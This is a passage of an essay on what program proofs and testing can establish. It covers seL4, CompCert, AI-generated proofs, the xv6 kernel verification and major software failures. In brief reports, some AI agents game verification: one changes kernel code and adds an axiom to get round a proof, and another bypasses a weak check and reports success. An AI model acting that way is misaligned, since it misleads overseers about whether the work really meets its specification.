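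Security proofs are a good example. Suppose a programmer proves that a messaging program encrypts every message before sending it. It does not follow that an eavesdropper can't read the messages, unless the encryption is also secure. Paulson notes that people who verify secure systems typically just assume that nobody can break the encryption. Cryptographers often support this assumption with another proof, which shows that anyone who could break the encryption could also solve a certain mathematical problem. The argument then has three parts:

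- The program encrypts every message. (Proved.)
- Anyone who can break the encryption can solve the problem. (Proved.)
- Nobody can solve the problem in a reasonable time. (Assumed.)

The main evidence for the assumption is that capable people have tried to solve the problem and failed.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) does not name the algorithms. It says the weaknesses are "in the underlying mathematics", have always existed, and are not an immediate threat to the public. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) describes them as weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems used for encryption.

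If a security proof assumed that one of those problems was harder than it is, every step of the proof is still valid and a checker would still accept it. The program has not changed either. But the proof no longer gives people a reason to believe its conclusion about how hard the messages are to read, although they may still be hard to read.

Such an assumption can be much easier to refute than to support. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that no production system depended on. No number of failed attacks would have proved that HAWK was secure, but Green points out that anyone can confirm this attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and checking whether it recovers the keys.

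The joint statement gives the general rule that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". AI models now make some of those attempts. De Millo and colleagues made a similar point about theorems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027 to newer standards that rest on different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. The messaging program could switch to these standards and keep the proof that it encrypts every message. Only the argument that the encryption is secure would have to be replaced.

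## How far proof has been carried in practice

A four-step proof is enough to show that a short division program is correct. Programmers have also proved much larger programs correct, and other people have then searched them for faults. These searches provide evidence of how often a proof's assumptions fail, which the proof itself cannot establish.

### The seL4 kernel

The most thorough example is seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating-system kernel cut down to the few services that need full control of the machine. Its designers kept it small because nothing protects the rest of the computer from a fault in the kernel. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly in the original version. The group's proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of C it covered.

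The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel:

- An abstract specification describes what each operation does, but not how.
- A detailed design adds the algorithms and data structures. The developers wrote it as a working prototype in the programming language Haskell.
- The C code is the program that actually runs.

One part of the proof shows that the design does only what the abstract specification allows, and the other shows that the C code does only what the design allows. The C code therefore cannot do anything that the abstract specification forbids. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give the cost:

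| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the design meets the abstract specification | 8 |
| Proof that the C code meets the design | 3 |

Proving the kernel correct took about nine times as much work as building it. In the longer of the two proofs, 80 percent of the effort went into invariants. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar new kernel would take about eight person-years, including the proof, because the tools already existed.

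A later proof showed that the machine code behaves like the C code, so the compiler no longer had to be trusted. Others showed that the specification implies security properties, for example that one program cannot change another's data without permission. The proofs still assume that the hand-written assembly code, the startup code, the cache management and the hardware are correct.

The designers also made compromises to keep the proof manageable. The kernel mostly finishes one operation before it responds to an interrupt, a signal from a device that needs attention. This leaves fewer possible orderings of events to reason about, but the guaranteed response time in 2014 was 481 microseconds, about ten times longer than Klein and colleagues thought achievable.

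### A compiler and two cloud services

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the original program requires. The proof covers optimisation, where a compiler rewrites a program to run faster and can easily change what the program does. Xavier Leroy, who led the project, reported in 2009 that it had taken three person-years and about 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq).

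Companies usually prove less about their software. Amazon's cloud business has verified Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what in a computer system. Cloudflare and MongoDB also use Cedar. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), Amazon's engineers rigorously tested a Lean specification of Cedar against the Rust program that customers run. Testing therefore links the mathematics to the working program, as it often does in engineering.

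Trying to verify a program can be worthwhile even if the attempt fails. *Role, cost, and complexity of software in the real-world* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug in Amazon's DynamoDB database that had survived design reviews, code reviews and testing. It also mentions a bug in the sorting algorithms of Python and Java, which programmers all over the world had been using. Researchers found that bug with a proof tool called KeY.

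### Where testers found the faults

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions, and compared their outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so they did not need to know the correct output.

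Researchers tested CompCert, a formally verified compiler, for about six years of processor time and found no faults in its middle section, which does most of the optimising. Every other compiler they tested had faults there. They did find faults in other parts of CompCert. Some were in its front end, which the proof did not then cover. Another was in its formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction, so CompCert could produce an instruction with a number too big to fit.

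Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2017, when they studied three verified distributed systems (programs that run on several computers at once). They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. None was in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified parts to the network and the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

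The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect, meaning a departure from the specification, in its verified code since 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in every kind of unverified code that the kernel relies on, including the start-up code. Because the proof rules out functional correctness defects, their absence is mainly evidence that the proof checker and the mathematical model of C are sound.

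In all three cases the proof worked where it applied, and the faults were in the specification or the trusted base. That is a strong reason to test those parts hardest. The 16 bugs in these three systems are also a reason to doubt any failure rate inferred from a proof alone.

### Proofs written by AI

Verified software stayed rare because proofs took so much work. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes this solely to people having to write the proofs by hand. The effort seL4 required was not unusual. *PROMISE* (2026) reports nearly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 7,000 lines of another kernel, CertiKOS.

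Early language models helped only a little. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash achieved 38 percent proof coverage on FSCQ, a verified file system. Even in May 2026, models were much better at writing programs than at proving them correct. *VeriContest* (2026) describes a benchmark of about a thousand programming-contest problems, for which the best model wrote correct programs 97.5 percent of the time. Given a correct program and its specification, it produced an acceptable proof in Verus, a verifier for Rust, for only 13.8 percent of the problems.

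Five months later, Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues translated 1,007 programs and their specifications into 1,325 Lean theorems (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). The model proved them in about 35 hours for $1,792, with a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per proof.

One of the programs reverses the digits of a whole number. It keeps the digits still to be reversed in one variable and the answer so far in another. For 123, the two variables go from 123 and 0 to 12 and 3, then 1 and 32, then 0 and 321. The model found the invariant the proof needed, which is that finishing the reversal from any of these pairs gives the same answer. It wrote the whole proof, about 150 lines, in about two minutes.

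The two results are not directly comparable, because Serbanuta and colleagues allowed up to 40 submissions per theorem and returned Lean's error messages after each. They therefore also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task, with ten attempts, on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It solved 49, but those proofs were public, so it might have seen them in training. Nobody had published Lean proofs of the 1,325 theorems. Serbanuta and colleagues make the verifier they were testing, but Lean's check of the proofs does not depend on who wrote them.

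Larger programs are harder to verify because their proofs depend on one another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 43 software projects, with 2,705 specifications, and asked for both the code and the proofs. Within 90 minutes per project, the best agent, running GPT-5.5, proved 87.3 percent of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. The remaining specifications often needed long chains of intermediate results that several proofs could share. The models tested were older than Opus 5.5, so current ones may well do better.

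### A Unix kernel in 102 days

The strongest evidence about large programs comes from xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes how two researchers at MIT verified its kernel with teams of AI agents. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, and nobody had designed it to be verified. The project took 102 days and produced 1.6 million lines of Rocq, of which the agents wrote about 1.27 million. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000.

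Under one of the theorems, if somebody types `echo hello world`, the system can respond only by printing "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. This holds on eight processor cores, whatever order their steps happen in, and after a power cut at any moment. The proof starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct, and it covers the start-up and assembly code that the seL4 proofs assumed to be correct. It does not show that the system will ever print anything, or that one process cannot learn another's secrets, though the seL4 team did prove a property of this second kind.

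The project still took far less work than the first seL4 proof. Two people spent 102 days on it, or about half a person-year, compared with 20.5 person-years for seL4. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on years of research by others, including a published formal model of the processor, so AI does not explain the whole difference.

The work uncovered ten bugs in the kernel and one in a user program. One bug could occur when one process deleted a file while another created one, leaving a record on the disk that belonged to no file until the next restart. In another, the kernel never switched on a processor setting that is off at startup under the official specification. This bug had gone unnoticed because people had tested xv6 only on an emulator, which started with the setting on.

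AI also reduced the work of repairing the proof when the program changed, which had been one of De Millo and colleagues' main worries. Any change to xv6 moves instructions around in the compiled kernel and breaks many proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the kernel 26 times, and for the 25 updates they could measure, the median repair took 35 minutes of agent time and two human prompts.

The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts, most of them short, and had to supply many of the important ideas. When the agents worked on the file system, for example, they described every operation in terms of individual bytes on the disk, and the proofs became unmanageable. The researchers made them reason about files and directories instead. Another agent, unable to complete a proof, changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, which got round a bug it had not noticed.

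Rocq checks the proof, but people still need to check what was proved. The definitions behind the `echo` theorem take up 4,627 lines, plus about 21,000 for the processor model. Near the end of the project, the researchers learned that their theorem about surviving power cuts was vacuous because it assumed that the machine restarted with a fresh disk every time, which left no earlier data to preserve. An agent had recorded this in a part of a long design document that the researchers had not read.

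Kaashoek and Zeldovich also tested their model of the machine against an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor. Their 77 tests revealed 35 discrepancies. Most did not matter to xv6, but one led them to revise the proof. Their model assumed that a disk handles requests in the order it receives them, which the emulator's disk did not always do.

### Proofs of too little

As the division example showed, a program that does nothing useful can meet a specification that is too weak. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often something like this happens. They rebuilt a published system in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and ran it on simple programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. But 94.7 percent of those had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked properties such as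 termination, not whether the results were right. Only 1.9 percent had a postcondition that referred to the separate specification. The system did not instruct the model to write postconditions, so these figures are weak evidence of whether models can write them. But they show how misleading it can be to report only the percentage of programs that a verifier accepts.

Vempaty and colleagues' system required every program to have a postcondition linked to the specification. Even so, 11.5 percent of the verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 14.8 percent failed on another. If the tests and tools were correct, the specifications for those programs did not capture what the tasks required.

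Similar mistakes occur in more serious software. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security programs that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Ada/SPARK, a language designed for critical systems. One encoder worked for only one of the settings it was meant to support. Another program had part of its key derivation in the wrong order but still passed every proof. Methods weaker than proof, including known test cases, trials with other people's software, and human review of the specifications, caught such faults. In another case, an agent bypassed a weak check and reported success.

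Human review can also miss mistakes in specifications. Ye and colleagues reviewed every specification in their benchmark by hand, but also let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference program violated it. These proofs exposed several errors that the reviewers had missed. But such proofs cannot detect a specification that requires too little. In five cases, agents replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler, slower one that was easier to verify. The new programs still met every specification, because none ruled out slower programs.

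### Half a million lines in eleven days

AI has also made it much faster to write programs that nobody proves correct. Bun is a widely used tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic, used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments, from the language Zig into Rust. Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the translation took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of the model working at once, and would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. He thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

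Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests and did not try to prove that the two versions behave alike. The tests are in TypeScript, so they work with either version. On one platform, the suite makes about 1.4 million checks. At least two other copies of the model reviewed each change, with instructions to assume that it was wrong, and Sumner compared much of the code himself. He merged the new version once it passed every test on all six platforms. The Rust compiler also rules out some kinds of memory error, except in the roughly 4 percent of the code that programmers have marked as exempt.

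These checks missed at least 19 faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed. One fault came from code that looked almost the same in both languages. The Zig version used `assert`, which always runs the instruction inside it, but the Rust version used `debug_assert!`, which is left out of the released program along with that instruction. The instruction added a file to a list that the development server needed, so the code worked in debugging versions but broke in the released one.

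After the merge, Sumner's team began running Bun's parsers, the parts that read program text, on automatically generated inputs. About 100 billion runs led to around 15 fixes. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, according to Sumner, and the programmer Simon Willison found evidence of this in his own copy (Willison, 2026). Claude Code's use of the Rust version is weak evidence about rare faults.

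Proof is no longer the bottleneck for short programs that already have a specification, but it still limits the speed of work on large ones. Sumner's agents translated about 49,000 lines a day, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified about 65, though their figure includes the time they spent developing the method. They found that the slowest part was revising specifications that a proof had shown to be too weak.

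More computing power could speed up the search for proofs, but somebody would still have to decide what to prove about Bun. A full specification would have to cover a JavaScript runtime, a package manager and a test runner, among other things. It would be quicker to use the old program as the specification and prove that the new one always behaves the same way, but then each of the new version's fixes for 128 bugs in the old one would count as a fault.

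## What famous software failures show

A software disaster is evidence that a program was faulty or that its specification was wrong. It counts against verification methods only if engineers used them and still missed the problem. Proof covers only a small part of the software that people rely on, and those who doubt that the rest can be verified often cite the same five disasters: the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, the first Ariane 5 rocket, the Boeing 737 MAX, the Post Office's Horizon accounting system and the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024.

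### Missing precautions

The Therac-25 treated cancer with an electron beam or with X-rays, which required roughly a hundred times the beam current. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the stronger beam came on with the turntable in the wrong place, the patient received a massive overdose. Earlier machines had hardware interlocks to prevent this, but the Therac-25 replaced many of them with software checks. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, count six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal. No official body investigated, so Leveson's account in *Medical Devices*, the most detailed one, relies on lawsuits, correspondence and government records.

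In Texas in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays, quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons, and switched on the beam. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose of 6 units instead of the intended 202. The machine often paused, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient died five months later. Simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of 180. The fault appeared only when an operator edited the entry fast enough. A different fault caused an overdose in 1987. A one-byte counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the software skipped a safety check whenever the counter was at zero.

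The manufacturer, AECL, had left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis, which gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10<sup>−11</sup> without justification. AECL's quality manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then admitted under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. The older Therac-20's software contained the same fault that caused the Texas overdose, but nobody was hurt because that machine still had hardware interlocks.

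The security company CrowdStrike sells a program that runs inside the Windows kernel, where a crash stops the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a new file of rules for detecting attacks, and about 8.5 million computers crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the rules, which could refer to 21 values, and the program, which supplied only 20. Earlier rules and all 12 automated test cases accepted anything as the 21st value, so the program never tried to read it. One of the new rules required a specific 21st value, so the program read past the end of its list and crashed.

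A bounds check, one of the oldest precautions in programming, would have prevented the crash by making sure that a position exists before the program reads it. CrowdStrike checked the new file with a separate tool, but that tool also assumed 21 values. The company did not try the new rules in the real program first, and it did not release them in stages. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that such files had not gone through the same tests and reviews as software updates.

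### Wrong requirements

The first Ariane 5 broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the failure to two units that measured the rocket's motion, whose software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One calculation converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit. The backup unit shut down first. A fraction of a second later the main unit, which ran identical software, shut down for the same reason and sent out diagnostic data. The rocket's computer treated this as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

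The calculation served no purpose after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, engineers had let it keep running so that they could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. They kept it on Ariane 5 mainly to avoid changing software that worked.

The engineers had looked for this kind of fault and identified seven variables that might cause one. To limit the load on the computer, they protected only four, reasoning that the other three could not get too large. For the speed-related number, this was true on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5. The project's partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the units' specification, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the reasoning. The specification also required a unit to shut down after any such error. Shutting down makes sense for a random hardware fault,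 which a backup can cover, but not for a fault that both units share. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the problem.

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor was wrong and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed. The crashes killed 346 people. Indonesia's accident investigators found that Boeing had accepted the reliance on one sensor because it made wrong assumptions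 about how pilots would respond.

MCAS did what Boeing had specified, so a proof that it met its specification would have succeeded, as it would have for the Airbus at Warsaw. Boeing's corrected version compares both sensors and pushes the nose down only once each time they indicate too steep an angle.

### Horizon

From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches across the United Kingdom. Horizon sometimes showed that money was missing when none was. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew this before the system went into use, and that a number of Post Office employees knew or should have known it. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". It made the people who ran branches pay for the shortfalls and prosecuted many of them. The inquiry estimates that courts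 convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. By mid-2025 about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation. Families attributed 13 suicides to the false shortfalls, a link the inquiry could not confirm but considered a real possibility.

The Post Office's Horizon system had coding faults. Fraser's High Court *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists 29 problems, although five of them had no effect on branch accounts. One problem affected branches from 2000 to 2010, and another entry covers faults that earlier repairs had introduced. Fraser found that the system was "not remotely robust" in its first decade (Henderson Chambers, *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, 2020).

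But these faults did so much harm because of how people used the output. Branch managers began complaining about Horizon almost as soon as it arrived. Their complaints were evidence of its failures, but the Post Office resisted them for years. The Law Gazette reported that Fraser compared the Post Office's position to "maintaining that the earth is flat".

Even much more reliable software would not have justified treating every shortfall as real. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts once a week, and the software shows a false shortfall only once in every 10,000 balances. It would still show about 50 false shortfalls a year. If theft caused another 50, about half of the people under suspicion would be innocent. A sceptic about verification would have been right to object that the Post Office was claiming far more for its software than testing could have established.

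### Could known methods have prevented them?

Of the five cases, the 737 MAX is the best evidence that verification has a limit, because no test or proof against a specification can show that the specification is right. But safety analysts routinely look for single points of failure, parts whose failure alone can cause a disaster, and the sensor was one. The Ariane requirement was also wrong, but a test that the Board considered feasible would have revealed the consequences. The Therac-25 and CrowdStrike cases mostly involve precautions that the companies left out. Horizon had many faults, but the worst harm came after people had reported its failures.

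A sceptic could object that this is hindsight. After any failure, somebody can name a test that would have caught it, just as anyone who knows about the billing program's fault can expose it with one order for £100. That does not mean engineers could have run every test that might have mattered. The objection has some force for the Therac-25, because Leveson thinks its design made its known errors unlikely to show up in standard testing.

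But some precautions work even when no one has foreseen the particular fault. A hardware interlock blocks a dangerous beam whatever the software has done wrong. A bounds check stops a program from reading past the end of any list, and a staged release limits the damage from any bad update. All three were well known before the failures. They make a program's faults much less dangerous, though they do not show that it has none.

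Companies do not always keep hardware backups. In *The Therac-25*, written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson observes that software often controls the ones that remain.

### Uneventful flights

Five disasters cannot show how often software fails. Investigators write long reports about a rocket that explodes, but an accounting system that balances correctly every week attracts no attention. Bernardi and colleagues point out that prevention is hard to measure for the same reason. When a method finds a bug, programmers fix it and the failure never happens, so there is little to record. Even a longer list, such as the analysis they cite of 606 failures at 314 companies, cannot give a failure rate without a count of the programs that ran without trouble.

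The public record leaves out many failures as well as nearly all the successes. Horizon's failures were mistaken for theft. The physicist at the Texas hospital said AECL had told him it knew of no other overdoses, although an accident had happened in Hamilton, Ontario, seven months earlier.

A fairer test is to choose a whole class of systems in advance and count every serious failure in it. This is nearly possible for airliners, because investigators examine almost every crash. In the nearly 30 years that Daniels and Tudor considered, no airliner in passenger service was lost because its software failed to meet requirements. Under the DO-178B and DO-178C standards, developers must trace each requirement to the code and the tests. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

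If the fleet averaged half its present size over those years, it flew about 1.3 billion hours. The failure-free rule would then put the rate of such losses below about one in 300 million hours for all the software on an aircraft combined. This figure is rough because aircraft of the same type share the same faults.

The phrase "failing to meet its requirements" excludes the two 737 MAX crashes, but passengers have good reason to include them. Including them gives two losses in 1.3 billion hours, which is still a very low rate. The rate for the 737 MAX alone was far higher, because that model had flown only a small fraction of those hours. Counting only losses also leaves out less serious failures. In 2008, for example, the flight-control software of a Qantas A330 mishandled bad sensor data and pitched the aircraft down twice, injuring more than 100 people.

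Even with these corrections, the record is strong evidence that people can have good grounds for relying on complex software. Nobody tested every path through these programs, and many are far longer than Symons and Horner's limit of 300 lines. However, most of this evidence came from years of flying. Passengers on the early flights of a new aircraft type had to rely on the development process, backup systems and pilots, and the record is not enough to determine how much each of these contributed to safety.

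### The flaws that AI found in 2026

A good record can also hide a large number of faults. Security researchers list publicly known vulnerabilities, faults that an attacker could use, in a shared catalogue called CVE. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for the year by 13 November 2026. Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, twice its total of 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the company is seeing to people searching with AI. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that researchers at that company counted 5,045 new disclosures in January and 10,740 in August.

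Many of the flaws were in software that people had used and tested for years. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October alone, more than in any previous full year, according to the site Krebs on Security. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that researchers had found them in audits using models from OpenAI and Google. News of the flaws leaked early, and organizations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily restricted access to their sites.

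These numbers partly reflect how hard people are looking for flaws. The fault in Java's binary search existed for nine years before anyone noticed it, and many of the flaws that researchers recorded in 2026 are also older than the tools that found them. The doubling in a year therefore does not show that software became twice as bad. Some of the increase may come from new code, a great deal of which AI writes, but the totals do not separate old faults from new ones.

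Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. VulnCheck puts it at about 1.4 percent, and says it has stayed stable. In July, Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported a similar share for flaws that AI had found. But a stable share of a growing total means more attacks. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. (The two companies must be counting differently, since 1.4 percent of 100,000 is 1,400.)

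Software flaws take longer to fix than to find. Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws that its models have found, and in November VulnCheck counted 217 on it that were marked as fixed. Another 4,866 had been reported to the software's maintainers but were not yet marked as fixed. A tool can search many projects at once, but someone who knows each program still has to confirm that a flaw is real and repair it without breaking anything else.

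### Rare failures and deliberate attacks

Software can contain thousands of faults and still work well, because most faults cause failures only in unusual circumstances. If faults act separately, a program's failure rate is roughly the sum of its faults' individual rates. Littlewood and Strigini cited faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years. A program with 1,000 such faults and no others would fail about once in five years. Its users would reasonably call it reliable, and a month of testing would probably reveal no failures.

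Some faults are so unlikely to appear by chance that even millions of users would never encounter them. Suppose a program fails only when a message contains one particular 64-bit value. Random messages would contain it about once in 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> tries, but an attacker who read the code could send it on the first try.

The attacker in this example does not follow the operational profile, so a failure rate measured from ordinary use gives no protection. If the billing program's fault worked in the customer's favour, someone who had found it could place every order for exactly £100 and make the program fail each time. A more useful measure against such a person is how much work it takes to find a fault, which AI has greatly reduced.

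Fixing most of the faults may not help much, because an attacker often needs only one. Suppose a program has 1,000 exploitable faults, and an attacker's search has a 5 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. If the developers fix 900, the chance that the attacker finds at least one of the remaining 100 is

1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.994

To bring this chance below one half, the developers would have to leave no more than 13.

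This calculation assumes that developers and attackers find different faults. If both use similar tools, they will tend to find the same ones, so developers who search first can remove the faults an attacker would probably have found. Fixing even a few hundred could then make a large difference. This is a good reason to give defenders early access to the best tools, but early access helps only if they repair what they find and users install the repairs.

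Releasing a repair can help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program can show where the fault was. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to make this comparison. Anyone who has not installed the new version is then easier to attack than before the release. The risk from a known fault therefore depends partly on how quickly thousands of organisations update their computers, which no test of the program can measure.

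Proof has an advantage over statistical testing here because it also covers the inputs an attacker would choose. Someone attacking the seL4 kernel has to look for weaknesses in its trusted base rather than in the code the proof covers.

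## Scientific simulations as a test case

A scientific simulation can fail less obviously than a rocket that explodes, by producing a number that is wrong but plausible. Scientists often run simulations because they have no other way to get the number. This makes simulations a hard case for verification, and they are the case that first worried Symons and Horner.

### Answers that nobody can check

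Companies looking for gas send sound into the ground and record the echoes. Their programs turn the recordings into a picture of the rock layers below, which nobody can see directly. Hatton points out in *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method* that even drilling a well doesn't settle whether the picture was right, because drilling disturbs the rock. Simulations of past climates have a similar problem, since nobody can go back to take measurements. In such fields, a tester may have only a rough idea of the right answer, and so no test oracle that could catch a moderate error.

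Many scientists assume that a mistake in the code will be obvious when they run the whole model. According to *Examining random and designed tests to detect code mistakes in scientific software*, they therefore test mainly for validation and seldom look for code mistakes specifically.

Even when a measurement shows that an answer is wrong, the cause can be hard to identify. Suppose a program predicts how a cup of coffee cools from 90°C in a room at 20°C. In theory, the difference between the two temperatures shrinks at a rate of 5 percent a minute. After 20 minutes it should have fallen from 70 degrees to 70e<sup>−1</sup>, or 25.8, which puts the coffee at 45.8°C. Three quite different mistakes give almost the same wrong answer:

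- Code: the program always runs for one minute too long, and gives 44.5°C.
- Arithmetic: the program moves forward two minutes at a time, ignoring how the cooling slows down within each step, and gives 44.4°C.
- Theory: the scientist believes that the rate is 5.25 percent, and the program gives 44.5°C.

Checking the program against a thermometer would reveal an error but not its cause, and could even help to hide the fault. If the program runs a minute too long, and the scientist adjusts the rate until the answer at 20 minutes matches the thermometer, the rate comes out at 4.76 percent. The program is then right at 20 minutes but almost two degrees too low at five minutes.

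### Nine packages and one set of echoes

*The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) reports two large studies from the early 1990s of how much such errors matter in practice.

In one study, Hatton used static analysis to examine 3.3 million lines of Fortran and 1.9 million lines of C from programs in regular use across about 40 fields, including nuclear engineering and aerospace. The tools found about 12 serious faults per 1,000 executable lines of Fortran. For C, his table implies about 5, although his conclusion gives 8. A serious fault here is a misuse of the programming language that experienced programmers thought likely to cause trouble in some setting. Hatton did not run these programs, so the study does not show how many of their results were wrong.

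In the other study, Hatton and Andy Roberts, who worked at an oil company, compared the outputs of nine commercial packages for processing seismic data, all written in Fortran. Each had about 750,000 lines, of which the experiment used perhaps 150,000. The companies that wrote them were competitors and kept their code secret, so the packages had been developed independently. Every package processed the same recordings with the same 14 published algorithms, and a 46-page document specified all the settings. Hatton and Roberts compared the results after each stage.

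After the first stage, which only converts the data to another format, the packages agreed to within about 0.001 percent, apart from two small errors that their developers later confirmed. By the stage when a geologist would examine the picture, they agreed to only one or two significant figures. Hatton says that geologists need two or three significant figures for some conclusions, and that differences this large could lead a company to drill a $20 million well in the wrong place. In *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?*, Hatton and Roberts (1994) estimate that the disagreement grew by about 1 percent for every 4,000 lines of code.

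Hatton compared this with other sources of disagreement:

| Comparison | Significant figures in agreement |
|---|---|
| Limit of the arithmetic itself | 6 |
| One package on different computers and compilers | 4 |
| One package while its developers keep changing it | 1–2 |
| Independent packages on different computers | 1 |

He concluded that software faults, not hardware or rounding, caused most of the disagreement. The table alone doesn't prove this, because two correct programs can do the same calculation in a different order and round differently. More direct evidence came from some packages that had shifted the data by one or two positions, a sign of a common programming mistake. Several times, the researchers also reported a discrepancy to a package's developers, and each time the developers found a fault whose repair removed the discrepancy.

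The study measured agreement, not accuracy. If nine packages give different answers, most must be wrong, but the comparison can't show which. Hatton notes that the answers moved closer together as developers fixed faults, but that nobody could say what they were converging on. Even complete agreement would not have proved the answers right, since independently written programs can share mistakes, as Knight and Leveson found.

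Symons and Horner cite this work as evidence that errors accumulate in long programs, but they summarize it inaccurately. They say that Hatton took about 15 randomly chosen systems from diverse scientific fields and found that none gave more than one significant digit. He compared nine packages from a single field, and they were not randomly chosen. The number 15 may come from Hatton and Roberts, who mention that about 15 such packages existed. The diverse fields come from the other study, which did not compare outputs. Hatton believed the problem was general, because seismic software had fewer static faults than average, but he had not measured it in other fields.

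Symons and Horner also credit Hatton with showing that the output of randomly generated programs tends towards a single significant figure as the programs get longer. The paper they cite, *Power-laws and the Conservation of Information in discrete token systems* (Hatton, 2012), presents a theory of how large a program's components tend to be and tests it on 55.5 million lines of real software. By design, the theory does not consider what the symbols in a program mean, so it is hard to see how it could predict the accuracy of any result.

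Hatton found that large commercial programs from companies with better than average quality control gave results that differed in the second digit, and that some of the faults had gone unnoticed for years. But developers found those faults by comparing outputs, without testing every path.

### Too many steps to follow

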